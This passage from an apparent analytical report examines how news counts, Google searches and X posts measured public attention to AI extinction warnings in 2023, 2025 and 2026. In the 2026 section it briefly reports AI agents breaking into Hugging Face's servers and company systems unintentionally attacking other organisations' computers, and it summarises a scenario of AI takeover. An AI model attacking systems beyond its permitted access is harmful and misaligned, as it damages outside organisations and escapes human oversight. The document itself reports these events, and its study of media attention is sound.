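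The confounder also makes it unclear when the wave began. In its September press release, the Future of Life Institute credits its letter with having "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of warnings about AI risk, places the turning point in February. In Techdirt's *2023*, she traces the panic to a story by Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* about a disturbing conversation with Bing's chatbot. According to Microsoft, the story was one of the most-read in the newspaper's history. The disagreement comes partly from the choice of baseline. The onset would fall somewhere between December and February if coverage is compared with autumn 2022, but probably in the last days of March if it is compared with February, when coverage was already heavy.

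### News counts and the complaint about headlines

The best-known count of articles comes from Nerlich's Nexis search on 8 June 2023, which found over 2,000 on AI and "existential risk". That total goes back to 2005, so it doesn't measure coverage in spring 2023 alone. About 200 of the articles were in British newspapers, the first from 2007. Nerlich writes that AI as an existential risk had become "a major talking point" by the end of May. Her account of the year runs from the letter in March through Hinton's resignation to the statement, but she gives no daily or weekly numbers for any of them.

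The total could not be used to rank the two events anyway, because by 8 June newspapers had had ten weeks to write about the letter and only nine days to write about the statement. The wording of the query is also a problem, as it was for 2014, because the statement uses the phrase "risk of extinction", not "existential risk". The count would leave out an article that quoted the statement in full unless the article also used "existential risk".

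Media Cloud and GDELT both cover these weeks, but neither archive seems to have a published count of extinction warnings for them. The published GDELT data concern chatbots and companies. For example, a chart in the GDELT Project's *OpenAI Has Faded From Television News* (2024) shows that OpenAI had largely disappeared from television news by April 2024. That is useful background on interest in one company, but OpenAI could be in the news for many reasons besides extinction risk.

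Without counts, there are only impressions of the coverage, and they conflict. A writer for CNN's media newsletter complained that news organisations had treated the extinction statement as "just another headline", and that some major ones had carried no article about it on their homepages. At the end of the year, Weiss-Blatt wrote that both letters had received extensive coverage and that newspapers had filled their opinion pages with doomsday theories. The two disagree about whether the danger is real, and this shaped how they judged the amount of coverage. CNN's writer wanted coverage fit for a threat to the whole species, while Weiss-Blatt wanted much less than there was.

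Both could be right about the facts, because CNN's complaint concerns where articles appeared and how urgent they sounded, not how many there were. To test the complaint, someone would have to check which stories led saved copies of news homepages from 30 May. Comparing those with homepages from 29 March would show which event editors considered more important.

The newsletter's writer says that newsrooms handled the statement like all the other warnings of recent months, which suggests that it did not get much more attention than the pause letter. Goudarzi likewise introduced it on the day it came out as "yet another warning". Nerlich remembers a bigger stir, and some later writers on AI risk rate the statement as the most successful of these warnings at capturing public and media attention. None of these writers measured the attention. The best guess may be that the statement got a great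 deal of coverage from a press already used to such warnings.

Staff at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, wrote on 31 March of "intense media coverage". Akhil named the *Financial Times*, *Wired*, *The New York Times* and "a dozen others", and the institute's next newsletter, *Don't Look Up!* (Jones, 2023), added Fox, NBC, Vox and *The Economist*. These lists show that the story spread beyond the technology press, but they come from an organisation that wanted attention, and they can't be compared with a baseline or with coverage of the extinction statement.

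Some coverage of the letter was critical of it. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, published on 31 March, four researchers objected to the letter's use of their work. Other stories covered the false signatures. All of these count as attention to the letter, and some probably count as attention to AI risk, though they are about whether the organisers had behaved well. The extinction statement was one sentence with no footnotes, so it offered less to dispute. This is another reason why the letter's count could be higher even if the public was no more concerned in March than in May.

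### Searches for extinction risk

In late 2023 an AI governance researcher did the most detailed work on searches during this wave, to test the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as biased algorithms. The researcher, who disclosed being closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics, used Google search data from 1 January 2022 onward to compare interest in extinction risk with interest in AI ethics organisations, prominent critics and subjects such as copyright.

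The analysis rests on a simple causal model. Write G for search interest in AI generally, X for interest in extinction risk, and Y for interest in some other subject, such as algorithmic bias. In a linear version, the model is

X = aG + u

Y = bX + cG + v

where u and v stand for everything else that affects X and Y. General interest in AI raises both X and Y, and this is the ChatGPT confounder in mathematical form. The number of interest is b, the effect of extinction talk on the other subject once general interest is held fixed. In effect, the method compares periods in which people searched for AI equally often but searched for extinction risk more in one than in the other. If b is negative, extinction risk is crowding the other subject out. The estimate is valid only if u, v and whatever drives G are unrelated to one another.

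The researcher put every series on a common scale by measuring it in standard deviations. An effect of 0.3 means that when interest in extinction risk is one standard deviation higher, interest in the other subject is 0.3 standard deviations higher. A shift of that size would take a series from its 50th percentile to its 62nd. Across fourteen subjects, only four effects were clearly different from zero:

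| Subject searched for | Estimated effect of interest in extinction risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of AI hype | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 |
| Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |

Two of the effects are positive and two are negative, so the data do not show that extinction talk crowds out other concerns. The researcher acknowledges in the post that the model is certainly wrong in places, because it probably leaves out confounders, and that the result is weak evidence. Copyright is also an awkward test case, since most searches about it have nothing to do with AI.

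The analysis has two weaknesses specific to this spring. In the model, general interest in AI causes interest in extinction risk and never the reverse. But when a scientist as famous as Hinton leaves Google with a warning, some people will search for "AI". General interest is then partly an effect of the warnings, and holding it fixed removes some of the influence that the analysis is meant to measure. The second weakness is in the check on the method. The model gives positive effects of extinction talk on searches for Russell (0.3), Tegmark (0.2), Bostrom (0.1) and Yudkowsky (0.1), which the researcher took as a sign that it works. But Russell and Tegmark had both worked on the pause letter, and newspapers named them in the same articles that raised the subject of extinction. The letter could have led readers to search for the two men and for extinction separately, without one search leading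 to the other.

The charts are more useful than the model for studying peaks. The researcher shaded spring 2023 as a single stretch of heavy attention and found that interest in extinction risk, and in the people who warn about it, fell back towards its average afterwards. He lists GPT-4, the letter, Yudkowsky's article, Hinton's departure and the statement as causes, but does not say which event produced the highest point, or whether searches fell between March and May. Each series has its own scale, so the size of the peak can't be compared with interest in other topics such as copyright.

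Searches for AI risk declined, but searches for most neighbouring subjects did not. Average interest in eleven of the fourteen was higher in the months after the heavy coverage ended than in the months between ChatGPT's launch and the start of that coverage. Interest in "AI ethics" rose by 1.0 standard deviations and in copyright by 1.3, while interest in lethal autonomous weapons fell by 0.5. A researcher who used a broad topic covering all the harms of AI would mix a subject that was fading with several that were growing, which would exaggerate the rise in attention to AI risk and might completely hide its fall after the spring.

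Stewart's method from February would help supply the missing peak heights. Stewart plotted AI-related queries alongside familiar ones, including Taylor Swift, to give readers a sense of scale. Plotting "AI pause" and "AI extinction" in one window with a query that stays fairly steady through the spring would show their peaks in the same units, which separately standardised series can't do. The comparison would still depend on choosing the two phrases fairly.

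### Posts on X and new followers

Jess and Bayhan have the only daily social media data for the days around the letter. They collected tweets from 15 March to 12 April 2023 that contained one of six combinations of words, such as "ChatGPT" with "LLM" (large language model) or "OpenAI" with "generative". They then counted how many of these tweets each day contained "risk", "danger" or "harm", which they considered the most salient words in the letter.

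The count jumped on 28 March and returned to its earlier pattern the next day. Retweets of a few influential accounts accounted for a significant part of the jump. Jess and Bayhan conclude that conversations on the platform are short-lived. The timing of the jump fits a letter that leaked on social media and reached the press within hours.

Still, the tweets they collected are a poor sample of what people wrote about the letter. The search would miss a tweet saying only "Sign this, we need to pause AI", which contains none of the required word combinations. The researchers chose search terms to reach people who knew the technical vocabulary, and those people may have lost interest in a petition faster than everyone else. A plain text search for "harm" would also match "pharmacy" and "harmony" unless the researchers excluded them. The collection starts the day after GPT-4 came out, so the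 baseline is a fortnight in which people were already talking about a powerful new model. The jump might look bigger against an ordinary month.

The tone of the same tweets shows no wave. Two standard programs rated each message from −1 for very negative to 1 for very positive. The average stayed slightly above zero throughout, between 0.02 and 0.18 on one program and between 0.05 and 0.15 on the other. People wrote more about danger on 28 March, but the conversation as a whole did not turn negative, so sentiment alone would not have revealed the reaction to the letter.

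News about ChatGPT itself followed a separate timetable. Jess and Bayhan counted the interactions with Altman in each day's network. For the first three and a half weeks, the peak in each interval was between 5 and 17. From about 8 April, eleven days after the letter spread, it was 213. The letter is unlikely to have caused a jump that came so late, and a researcher who looked for the busiest moment in this corpus without marking the words for danger could have picked the wrong week. On 31 March, Italy's ban on ChatGPT over privacy was also in the news. The sample includes a tweet about the ban, which a broad query for AI dangers might well count.

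Marked tweets were back to normal on 29 March, the day *Fortune* and Reuters published. Taken literally, the dates mean that attention to the letter on X ended before newspaper coverage began. But a one-day gap is too small to trust, because the press and tweet dates may use different time zones, and the night of 28 March in America was already the 29th in Europe. Yudkowsky's article, also published on the 29th, had no visible effect on the count. This may reflect the choice of tweets more than how many people read the article.

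The search analysis also tracked how many Twitter followers critics of AI companies had gained since just before ChatGPT's launch. Their growth did not slow during the spring and seems to have sped up. At least three saw sudden jumps around the time of the heaviest coverage of extinction risk or just after it: Bender; Meredith Whittaker, who has long criticised the power of large technology firms; and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who writes about exaggerated claims for AI. Attention to the warnings apparently also drew followers to people who disputed them. The analysis does not date the jumps closely enough to tie them to the letter or the statement, and it gives no comparable figures for those who issued the warnings.

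The letter's signature totals are too inconsistent to use as another measure of the public's response. Kahn reported over 1,100 on the morning of 29 March, and Reuters more than 1,800 by 31 March. The institute claimed over 30,000 in its newsletter dated that same day, close to the 31,810 now shown on the letter's page. After the false names, the institute changed how it checked signatories, so the number displayed on any day depended on its staff as well as on the public. The total also can't fall when attention does.

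### One peak or two

The first press reports on the pause letter and the jump in X posts about danger both came on 28 or 29 March, although the letter is dated 22 March. Press coverage of the extinction statement can be dated to 30 May, but nobody seems to have published a daily series of searches or posts to compare with it. The tweets that Jess and Bayhan collected end 48 days before that, and the before-and-after comparison by Ryazanov and colleagues combines everything since ChatGPT's launch into one six-month block. Searches rose and fell over the spring, which is consistent with either one long peak or two short ones.

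An indicator could show two peaks only if it divides time finely enough. The table shows where each event falls in a weekly series that runs Sunday to Saturday, like Google's, and how many days were left in the month.

| Event | Public date | Week | Days left in the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of GPT-4 | 14 March | 12–18 March | 17 |
| Pause letter | 28–29 March | 26 March–1 April | 2 or 3 |
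| Hinton's departure from Google | reported by 2 May | 30 April–6 May | 29 |
| Senate hearing | 16 May | 14–20 May | 15 |
| Extinction statement | 30 May | 28 May–3 June | 1 |

Weekly data could separate the letter from the statement, which came nine weeks later, but not from Yudkowsky's article or Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which fall in the same week, that of 26 March. Hinton's departure from Google, the Senate hearing and the statement fall in separate weeks, with one week between each event and the next. A weekly chart might therefore show three small peaks in May or one broad hump, depending on how long people stayed interested after each event.

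Some methods would find a single peak in spring 2023 whatever the data looked like. For example, Conway and colleagues, in their work on American political disputes, merged peaks that were three months or less apart. The letter came out in March and the statement in May, so this rule would always merge their peaks. It would be reasonable for comparing that spring with the waves of 2015 or 2025, but not for deciding which document drew more attention.

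Monthly data would also make it easy to match a peak to the wrong event. If interest in a warning lasts a week or two, most articles about the pause letter appeared in April and most about the extinction statement in June. The March figure would then mostly reflect GPT-4, and a May peak would mostly reflect Hinton's resignation and the Senate hearing, although readers would be most likely to attribute it to the statement.

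## The resurgence of 2025

The events of spring 2023 came too close together for most indicators to separate them. Those of 2025 were further apart but concerned different dangers. A scenario of machines taking over, a lawsuit about a teenager's suicide, a book predicting human extinction and a call to ban superintelligence all drew attention to AI as a threat, but a query that finds articles or searches about one will miss many about the others. The available evidence suggests several bursts of attention rather than one wave. Searches for extinction barely rose. The year's oddest change, a jump in searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" in June, may not reflect public attention at all.

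### Four candidate causes

On 3 April Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years and, in one of its two endings, wipe out humanity. On 26 August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI over his suicide, which followed months of conversations with ChatGPT. Newspapers soon covered other deaths and delusions that relatives linked to chatbots.

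On 16 September Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On 22 October the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially every mental task. It calls for a ban on developing such systems until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

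| Event | Date in 2025 | Days since the previous event | Words likely to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | 3 April | – | the title, "takeover" |
| Raine lawsuit | 26 August | 145 | "suicide", "chatbot", "ChatGPT" |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 16 September | 21 | the title, "extinction" |
| Statement on superintelligence | 22 October | 36 | "superintelligence", "ban" |

Conway and colleagues merge peaks that are three months or less apart. Their rule would separate April from the rest and combine the last three events into one wave, which would begin with a death unrelated to extinction. Whether that death belongs in a history of attention to AI catastrophe depends on the query. A broad one, such as "AI" plus "danger", would include it.

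New products also kept AI in people's minds all year, as ChatGPT had done in 2023. Google ranked the searches that rose fastest worldwide in 2025 by comparing 1 January to 25 November with the same period of 2024. In the top ten, as listed by Search Engine Journal, Google's assistant Gemini came first and DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, came sixth. None of the ten was about the dangers of AI, but this is weak evidence about attention to AI risk, because searches on a niche subject could grow a great deal without appearing beside cricket matches and the iPhone 17.

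### Searches for extinction, suicide and regulation

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) contains the only published search series on AI catastrophe that runs into the second half of 2025. It plots worldwide Google Trends scores for "AI extinction", "AI suicide" and "AI regulation" from August 2021 to September 2025. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues want the public to press governments to regulate AI, and they use the series to help argue that talk of extinction is a poor way to achieve this.

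Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout, though they grew slowly and unevenly. They peaked in late May 2023, when the extinction statement came out. This published series adds to the record of that spring because it peaks at the statement and not at the pause letter, though a query containing "extinction" was always likely to favour the statement. The international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 had little effect on searches. Trippenbach and colleagues describe one further, smaller peak in August 2025, and none for *AI 2027*.

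Searches for "AI suicide" peaked in April 2023, October 2024 and August 2025, when the press covered the deaths of a Belgian man, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III of Florida, and Raine, respectively. The August 2025 rise was large and sudden. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until then, when they rose too.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that a concrete tragedy drew attention in a way that years of warnings about extinction had not. The timing fits, but there was also news about regulation that week. On 26 August, the day of the lawsuit, a newsletter they cite reported on new super PACs, American political committees that can raise unlimited money, which aimed to elect politicians who would avoid regulating AI. The school year was also starting, and "AI regulation" is the sort of subject teachers set for essays. Daily scores for each country would help because the lawsuit and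 the super PACs were both American stories. A similar rise in countries where few people read about either would need another explanation.

The August bump in "AI extinction" is harder to interpret. Trippenbach and colleagues treat it as a side effect of the suicide coverage, without explaining why someone upset by a boy's death would look up extinction. Perhaps the coverage led people to read about AI's dangers more generally. The timing is also unclear. Trippenbach and colleagues date the bump to mid-August and the suicide stories to late August, but a four-year window gives weekly scores, so both could be the same point on the chart. If the bump came a week or more before the stories, the stories didn't cause it.

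Their finding about "AI regulation" also depends on the scale. They charted "AI extinction" on its own first, but "AI regulation" appears only in a chart alongside "AI suicide". If the suicide query scores 100 at its peak, a query searched one five-hundredth as often scores 0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero. Interest in regulation could have doubled several times between 2021 and 2025 without visibly changing the chart. Low scores on this chart show only that people searched for a subject much less than they searched for AI suicide at its peak.

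The choice of search term also matters for *AI 2027* and the book, because a person who heard about either on a podcast would probably type its title. The flat line for "AI extinction" is therefore weak evidence that few people looked them up. The series also ends in September, so it covers at most the first two weeks after the book appeared and misses the October statement. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that *AI 2027* got short-term media attention but give no figures for it. They call search data an illustrative and limited guide to how much the public cares.

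They also tested messages, which measures persuasion instead of attention. On 20 and 21 October 2025, just before the statement on superintelligence came out, they surveyed 1,063 Americans using 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk ranked last overall.

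This method can only rank messages against each other, so last place doesn't mean that the extinction messages left people unmoved. Three messages are also a small sample for a theme. One badly received line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero. Still, mental health was among the weaker themes, even though it is one of the two closest to the suicide stories. A subject can lead many people to search Google without being what persuades them to sign something.

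### The plateau from 5 June to 1 August

Google Trends scores for two other queries, "AI risk" and "AI safety", followed a very different pattern that summer. They jumped on 5 June, stayed high through 1 August, and returned to their earlier steady growth on 2 August. None of the four events above happened during those 58 days.

Attention that follows an event rises steeply as the news spreads and peaks within days. It then falls, usually fast at first and more slowly later, because people lose interest at different times. On X, posts about AI danger jumped when the pause letter leaked and were back to normal the next day. Searches instead stayed high for 58 days with no clear decline, then fell with a half-life of less than a day. For an event to cause this pattern, new searchers would have to replace those who lost interest at almost exactly the same rate, and then nearly all of them would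 have to stop overnight.

A flat top with two sharp edges is more typical of something switched on and off, such as a computer program or a change in how Google processed the data. A scheduled human activity, such as a large online course that told its students to search for these phrases, could conceivably produce this shape too, but students are unlikely to search at the same rate every day.

Weekly or monthly averages would make the rise and fall look less abrupt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the daily score was 20 before the jump, 60 during the plateau and 20 afterwards. The weekly averages would be 37 in the week of 1 June, 60 for the next seven weeks and 54 in the week of 27 July. The monthly averages would be 20 in May, 55 in June, 60 in July and 21 in August, which looks like an ordinary two-month wave. A rule for finding peaks in monthly data would probably mark it, and anyone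 looking for a cause would find many AI news stories from June and July 2025 that might seem to explain it.

### The EU consultation

Someone asked in an online forum what had caused this pattern. One suggestion was a consultation by the European Commission's AI Office, which opened on 6 June and asked selected stakeholders how to apply the rules for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. The person who had asked found this plausible but noticed that the fall at the start of August didn't quite fit a six-week consultation.

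The start doesn't fit either, because the jump came on 5 June, the day before the consultation opened. Time zones don't explain the difference. According to Google, charts covering 30 days or more use Coordinated Universal Time, which is two hours behind Brussels in summer, so only searches made there in the first two hours of 6 June would have counted towards the 5th. A few organisations may have had advance notice, but that would more likely produce a gradual rise.

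The six-week consultation should have closed on 18 July, six weeks after 6 June, but the scores stayed high for two more weeks. People also tend to answer consultations near the deadline, so if respondents were responsible, searches should have climbed in mid-July and then dropped sharply, but the scores did neither.

If the consultation was the cause, "AI risk" should have risen far more than "AI safety". Google Trends counts longer searches that contain a term's words, so "AI risk" would include many searches for "high-risk AI systems", the subject of the consultation, while "AI safety" would not. Yet both jumped on the same day. The search series from Trippenbach and colleagues also counts against the explanation, since "AI regulation" should be one of the queries most affected by a consultation on AI regulation, and it stayed near zero until late August. The shared scale makes that evidence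 weaker, however.

One coincidence supports the theory. On 2 August 2025, the day the scores fell, the AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT began to apply. Companies preparing for that date would have had a reason to search before it. But new obligations usually prompt more questions when they take effect, and it would be odd for preparation to start on one particular Thursday and continue at a constant rate. Without evidence on where the searches came from, this explanation remains a guess.

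### Real interest or a fault in the data

Google does not appear to have published an explanation for the plateau. Its general guidance describes several ways a score can mislead, and two are worth testing here.

Random noise can produce a rise in a rarely searched phrase. In December 2025, social media users claimed that people abroad had searched for the name of a Bondi Beach attacker before the attack. Silk explains in *Bondi attacker search data is static, not a conspiracy* that spikes in the search data for such a rare name may not reflect any searches at all. Google also draws a new sample of about 10% of searches for each query, so the same chart can look noticeably different when someone runs it again. Noise could therefore explain a spike on 5 June, but it varies from day to day and can't explain a plateau. If it were equally likely to push each day's score up or down, the chance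 of 58 high days in a row would be about one in 290 quadrillion.

Automated searches fit the shape better. Google filters out most of them but says that, in rare cases, it deliberately leaves some in the data, because removing them would reveal to those responsible that it had identified them. A program that searched for "AI risk" and "AI safety" every day from 5 June to 1 August would produce this pattern, provided Google didn't discard its repeated searches as duplicates, but there is no evidence that anyone ran one.

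Chatbots that search the web for their users are another possible source. In August 2025, the marketing news site PPC Land reported that the investor Chris Camillo claimed a single request to an AI app could trigger hundreds of Google searches. Nobody had verified his tests, he had bet on a fall in the share price of Google's parent company, and he thought such searches were still a small part of the total. They should also have grown through 2025 along with chatbot use, and there is no obvious reason why they would have stopped on 2 August.

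Google's public list *Data anomalies in Search Console* records faults in a related product, which shows website owners how often their pages appear in search results. One is a logging error that lasted from 13 May 2025 to 27 April 2026. It is unlikely to explain the plateau, because it affected a different set of data, began 23 days before the plateau and continued for almost nine months after it ended.

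Google Trends did have a fault that autumn. In mid-October 2025 the scores of many unrelated queries surged at the same time and in the same shape, which TickerTrends' *Correcting the Signal* attributes to a change in how Google samples or scales its data. TickerTrends sells search data and was advertising its correction, so it had a reason to exaggerate the problem. But checking whether unrelated queries surge together is a sensible test for such faults, because people don't suddenly become more interested in consumer brands and emerging technologies on the same day and to the same degree.

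Every score is a share of the same total, so if Google had started counting fewer searches in that total on 5 June, every score would have jumped by the same factor. A researcher can test for this by charting "AI risk" with an unrelated query, such as "weather", and dividing one score by the other. The total cancels out, so the ratio depends only on the number of searches for each query. If the ratio jumped on 5 June, any fault would lie in the AI query and not in the total.

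Other checks could narrow it down further:

| Check | Result expected from real interest | Result expected from a fault or a program |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated queries | No change on 5 June | Same jump, if the total was wrong |
| Harmless AI queries, such as "AI recipes" | Little change | Same jump, if Google changed how it matches "AI" |
| Countries | Different increases, with a local reason for each | Identical steps everywhere, or a jump in one unlikely place |
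| Days of the week | Dips at weekends if professionals were searching | No change across the eight weekends |
| Longer phrases containing the query | Many different questions | One phrase repeated |
| News counts | More articles about AI risk in early June | No change |
| Wikipedia views | More views of articles on AI safety | No change |

The news and Wikipedia checks are the most useful because they don't depend on Google's data, though neither is conclusive. News coverage can stay flat while people search for a subject they found on TikTok, and an automated program might also open Wikipedia pages. Several checks that agreed would be convincing. Nobody appears to have published results from any of them, so the plateau shouldn't yet count as part of the 2025 resurgence.

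Trippenbach and colleagues mention no summer plateau in their charts for the related queries "AI extinction" and "AI regulation", which makes a fault affecting every query less likely. However, a plateau could easily go unnoticed in weekly scores this low.

### Alarm in the autumn press

On 15 October the media analyst Kurtz (2025) wrote in *Apocalypse Now?*, a Fox News column, that the press was "suddenly freaking out" about AI. He contrasted this with the previous year's "positive AI boomlet" of cheerful stories about trying ChatGPT. His column appeared a week before the statement on superintelligence, so the change he noticed can't have been a reaction to it.

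Kurtz's evidence for alarm about catastrophe is two opinion pieces. In *The New York Times*, Stephen Witt wrote about Yoshua Bengio's fear that an AI could engineer a pathogen capable of eliminating humanity. In *The Washington Post*, the political scientist Eric Oliver discussed the fear that AI will destroy us, but the passages Kurtz quotes describe what other people believe, and Oliver calls the data behind one 25% estimate of the risk "mysterious". A count of articles mentioning extinction would include Oliver's piece as part of the alarm even if he was mainly questioning it. The rest of the column covers fake videos of dead celebrities and a columnist who asks a chatbot about toaster settings. The column doesn't mention Raine or the book by Yudkowsky and Soares.

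Two essays in prominent newspapers could easily appear together by chance, so the column is better evidence of how the coverage felt to an experienced observer than of how much there was. The column's complaint is also the opposite of the one in CNN's media newsletter in 2023, whose writer thought the press was treating extinction too calmly.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a more systematic source, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It covers incidents, in which AI caused harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could have. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the company Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups together those about the same event. The monitor then selects the events that qualify as incidents or hazards.

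The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), published in February, sorts these reports into 14 themes. Over time, some themes take up a growing share of the coverage, others come and go, and others are declining. It highlights synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Because it covers reported harms from AI, it bears only indirectly on attention to a future catastrophe.

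A caution on the monitor's website is more relevant to the autumn. The OECD notes there that incidents may seem to be getting more attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. A January 2026 conference presentation on the monitor described the share as stable while the number rose. Neither account has the share rising. Kurtz may therefore have been right that he was reading more alarming articles than before, even if they made up no larger a share of AI coverage. Similarly, after ChatGPT launched, the number of articles about danger rose sevenfold, but their share rose much less.

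The monitor is also poor at detecting waves of attention because it counts events, not articles. Ideally, 400 articles about the Raine lawsuit would count as one incident, while four local scams with one article each would count as four. Publishing a book or an open letter harms nobody, so neither clearly qualifies as an incident. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* puts the 2025 average at about 330 reports a month, but an annual average can't show whether the autumn was busier than the spring.

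Data on reported harms roughly agree with the searches for the suicide stories. In January 2026 *Time* reported figures from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of harm from people's interactions with AI rose, including "ChatGPT psychosis", the popular name for delusions that develop during long conversations with a chatbot. Reports of deliberate misuse, mainly scams and disinformation, grew fastest and had increased eightfold since 2022. Harm to chatbot users appears to be the only subject on which both incident reports and searches rose in 2025. The database figures are annual, so they can't show whether reports peaked in the same weeks as searches.

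### The October statement

The statement on superintelligence is the hardest of the four events to measure. Trippenbach and colleagues' search data end before it, and Kurtz wrote before it. New Google Trends searches would be affected by the fault that TickerTrends described, which occurred only a week or so before the statement. A researcher who found that searches for "superintelligence" rose in October would need to compare them with unrelated queries before crediting the statement. The researcher should also use daily scores, because monthly data combine the fault and the statement in a single point.

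Google also publishes a list of queries whose searches are rising much faster than it predicted. It refreshes the list about every ten minutes but keeps only the last seven days. Researchers have archived these lists, with dates and the size of each surge, but the archive is missing about 14 days, mostly in September 2025, the month in which Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. The archive should still show whether the Raine lawsuit in August or the October statement produced a surge big enough for Google to list, though a subject as small as "AI extinction" might never qualify.

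There seems to be no published count of social media posts about *AI 2027*, the book or the statement, though supporters promoted all three heavily online. X has ended free access to its data, so a researcher would probably have to pay to build a daily series for October 2025 like the one Jess and Bayhan built for the pause letter.

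## The alarm of September 2026

The bursts of attention in 2025 had separate causes, and no published series tracks any of them day by day. The alarm of September 2026 began with a single post on X, and its start can be timed to the minute, but there is still little data on how the public responded. Most of the figures come from newspapers, newsletters and companies with something to sell, and they measure very different things.

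### From the Hugging Face attack to Coxon's resignation

In July, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter warning that people could lose control of AI if companies kept racing to build superintelligence without much stricter rules. More than 1,000 people signed it, according to *De ce se tem experții AI de dispariția omenirii*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. More controversy followed in August, after Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their systems had unintentionally attacked other organisations' computers.

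*Τζέικομπ Κόξον*, an article on the Greek news site Newsit, describes these events as worrying developments that had each failed to catch the public's attention. A *Wall Street Journal* article republished by the Hindustan Times describes a backlash that had been building for months against AI-enabled surveillance cameras, data centres and the threat to jobs. The two accounts are compatible, since a query for complaints about AI would probably have risen all summer while one for human extinction stayed low.

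On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *The Wall Street Journal* reported his warning the same day. Less than two hours after the post, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety testing team at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that he put the risk above 10% over the next decade. On 12 September Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on companies to work together to slow the development of the most powerful models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him.

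European sources date Coxon's post to 9 September, but it was still 8 September in the United States. X gives every post a number that encodes the time of posting. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), links to the first post, and its number works out to 00:04 on 9 September in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). That was 5:04 p.m. on the 8th in California and 8:04 p.m. in New York. Google's longer charts also use UTC, so the whole public reaction would appear in them from 9 September onwards.

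Another AI story broke on the 8th. Josh of Arc (2026) recalls in the newsletter *What the Hell Happened This Week?* that news spread on X early that morning that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid motion. It later emerged that the model had solved only part of the problem. A query for "AI" or "OpenAI" would pick up this story along with Coxon's warning, much as broad queries in spring 2023 picked up excitement about GPT-4. A query containing "extinction" or "kill us all" would exclude most of the Navier–Stokes coverage.

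### Views on X

Coxon's post had more than 90 million views within 24 hours, according to *Jetzt kennt jeder Jacob Coxon* in the Austrian newspaper Kleine Zeitung. The total was 169 million on 13 September according to paddo, and 171 million around 16 September according to Kleine Zeitung. On about 25 September, Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* still put it at just over 170 million.

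The differences between these figures give a rough daily series. The post drew over 90 million views on its first day, about 20 million a day until the 13th, and under a million a day after that, so more than half of its views came on 9 September (UTC). *Le tweet de Jacob Coxon, une vaste opération de manipulation ?*, an article in the French magazine L'ADN, reports that the post passed 150 million views within a few hours. If so, the figure of 90 million after a full day would be far too low. L'ADN probably took the total at the time of writing and attached it to the first evening.

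Kleine Zeitung writes that the message reached 171 million people, but X counts views, and one person can view a post several times. The number is still remarkable because Coxon had joined the platform only in January and said he had asked about ten people to share the post. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, shared it with his 50,000 followers within ten minutes. Elon Musk, who owns X, said he didn't believe a post from a new and almost inactive account had ever spread like this.

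paddo calculates that the thread had 28 times the views of the one in which Jan Leike, who had led safety work at OpenAI, explained his resignation in 2024. That would give Leike about six million. The comparison is useful because both men were insiders leaving a leading company over safety, although X may have changed what it shows people in the two years between them.

These figures cover only Coxon's post. They leave out views of Hubinger's reply, of posts by the many other AI company employees who voiced similar worries, and of the arguments about Amodei's essay. *The Wall Street Journal* reports that the posts by Coxon and a colleague together drew hundreds of millions of views. No source gives total reposts or a daily count of all posts about AI risk, like the one Jess and Bayhan built for the pause letter. Most posts on X get most of their views in the first day or two, so a series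 based on Coxon's post would almost certainly peak on the 9th, even if the discussion as a whole was livelier a week later.

### Newspapers and television

The first newspaper coverage was not simply a response to the post. L'ADN reports that *The Wall Street Journal*'s article, which included an interview with Coxon, appeared within hours of the post. The investor David Sacks, who led the Trump administration's AI policy until March, said an acquaintance had seen the article online 18 minutes before the post, which would be 7:46 p.m. in New York. Nobody can check this now because the newspaper has since updated the article.

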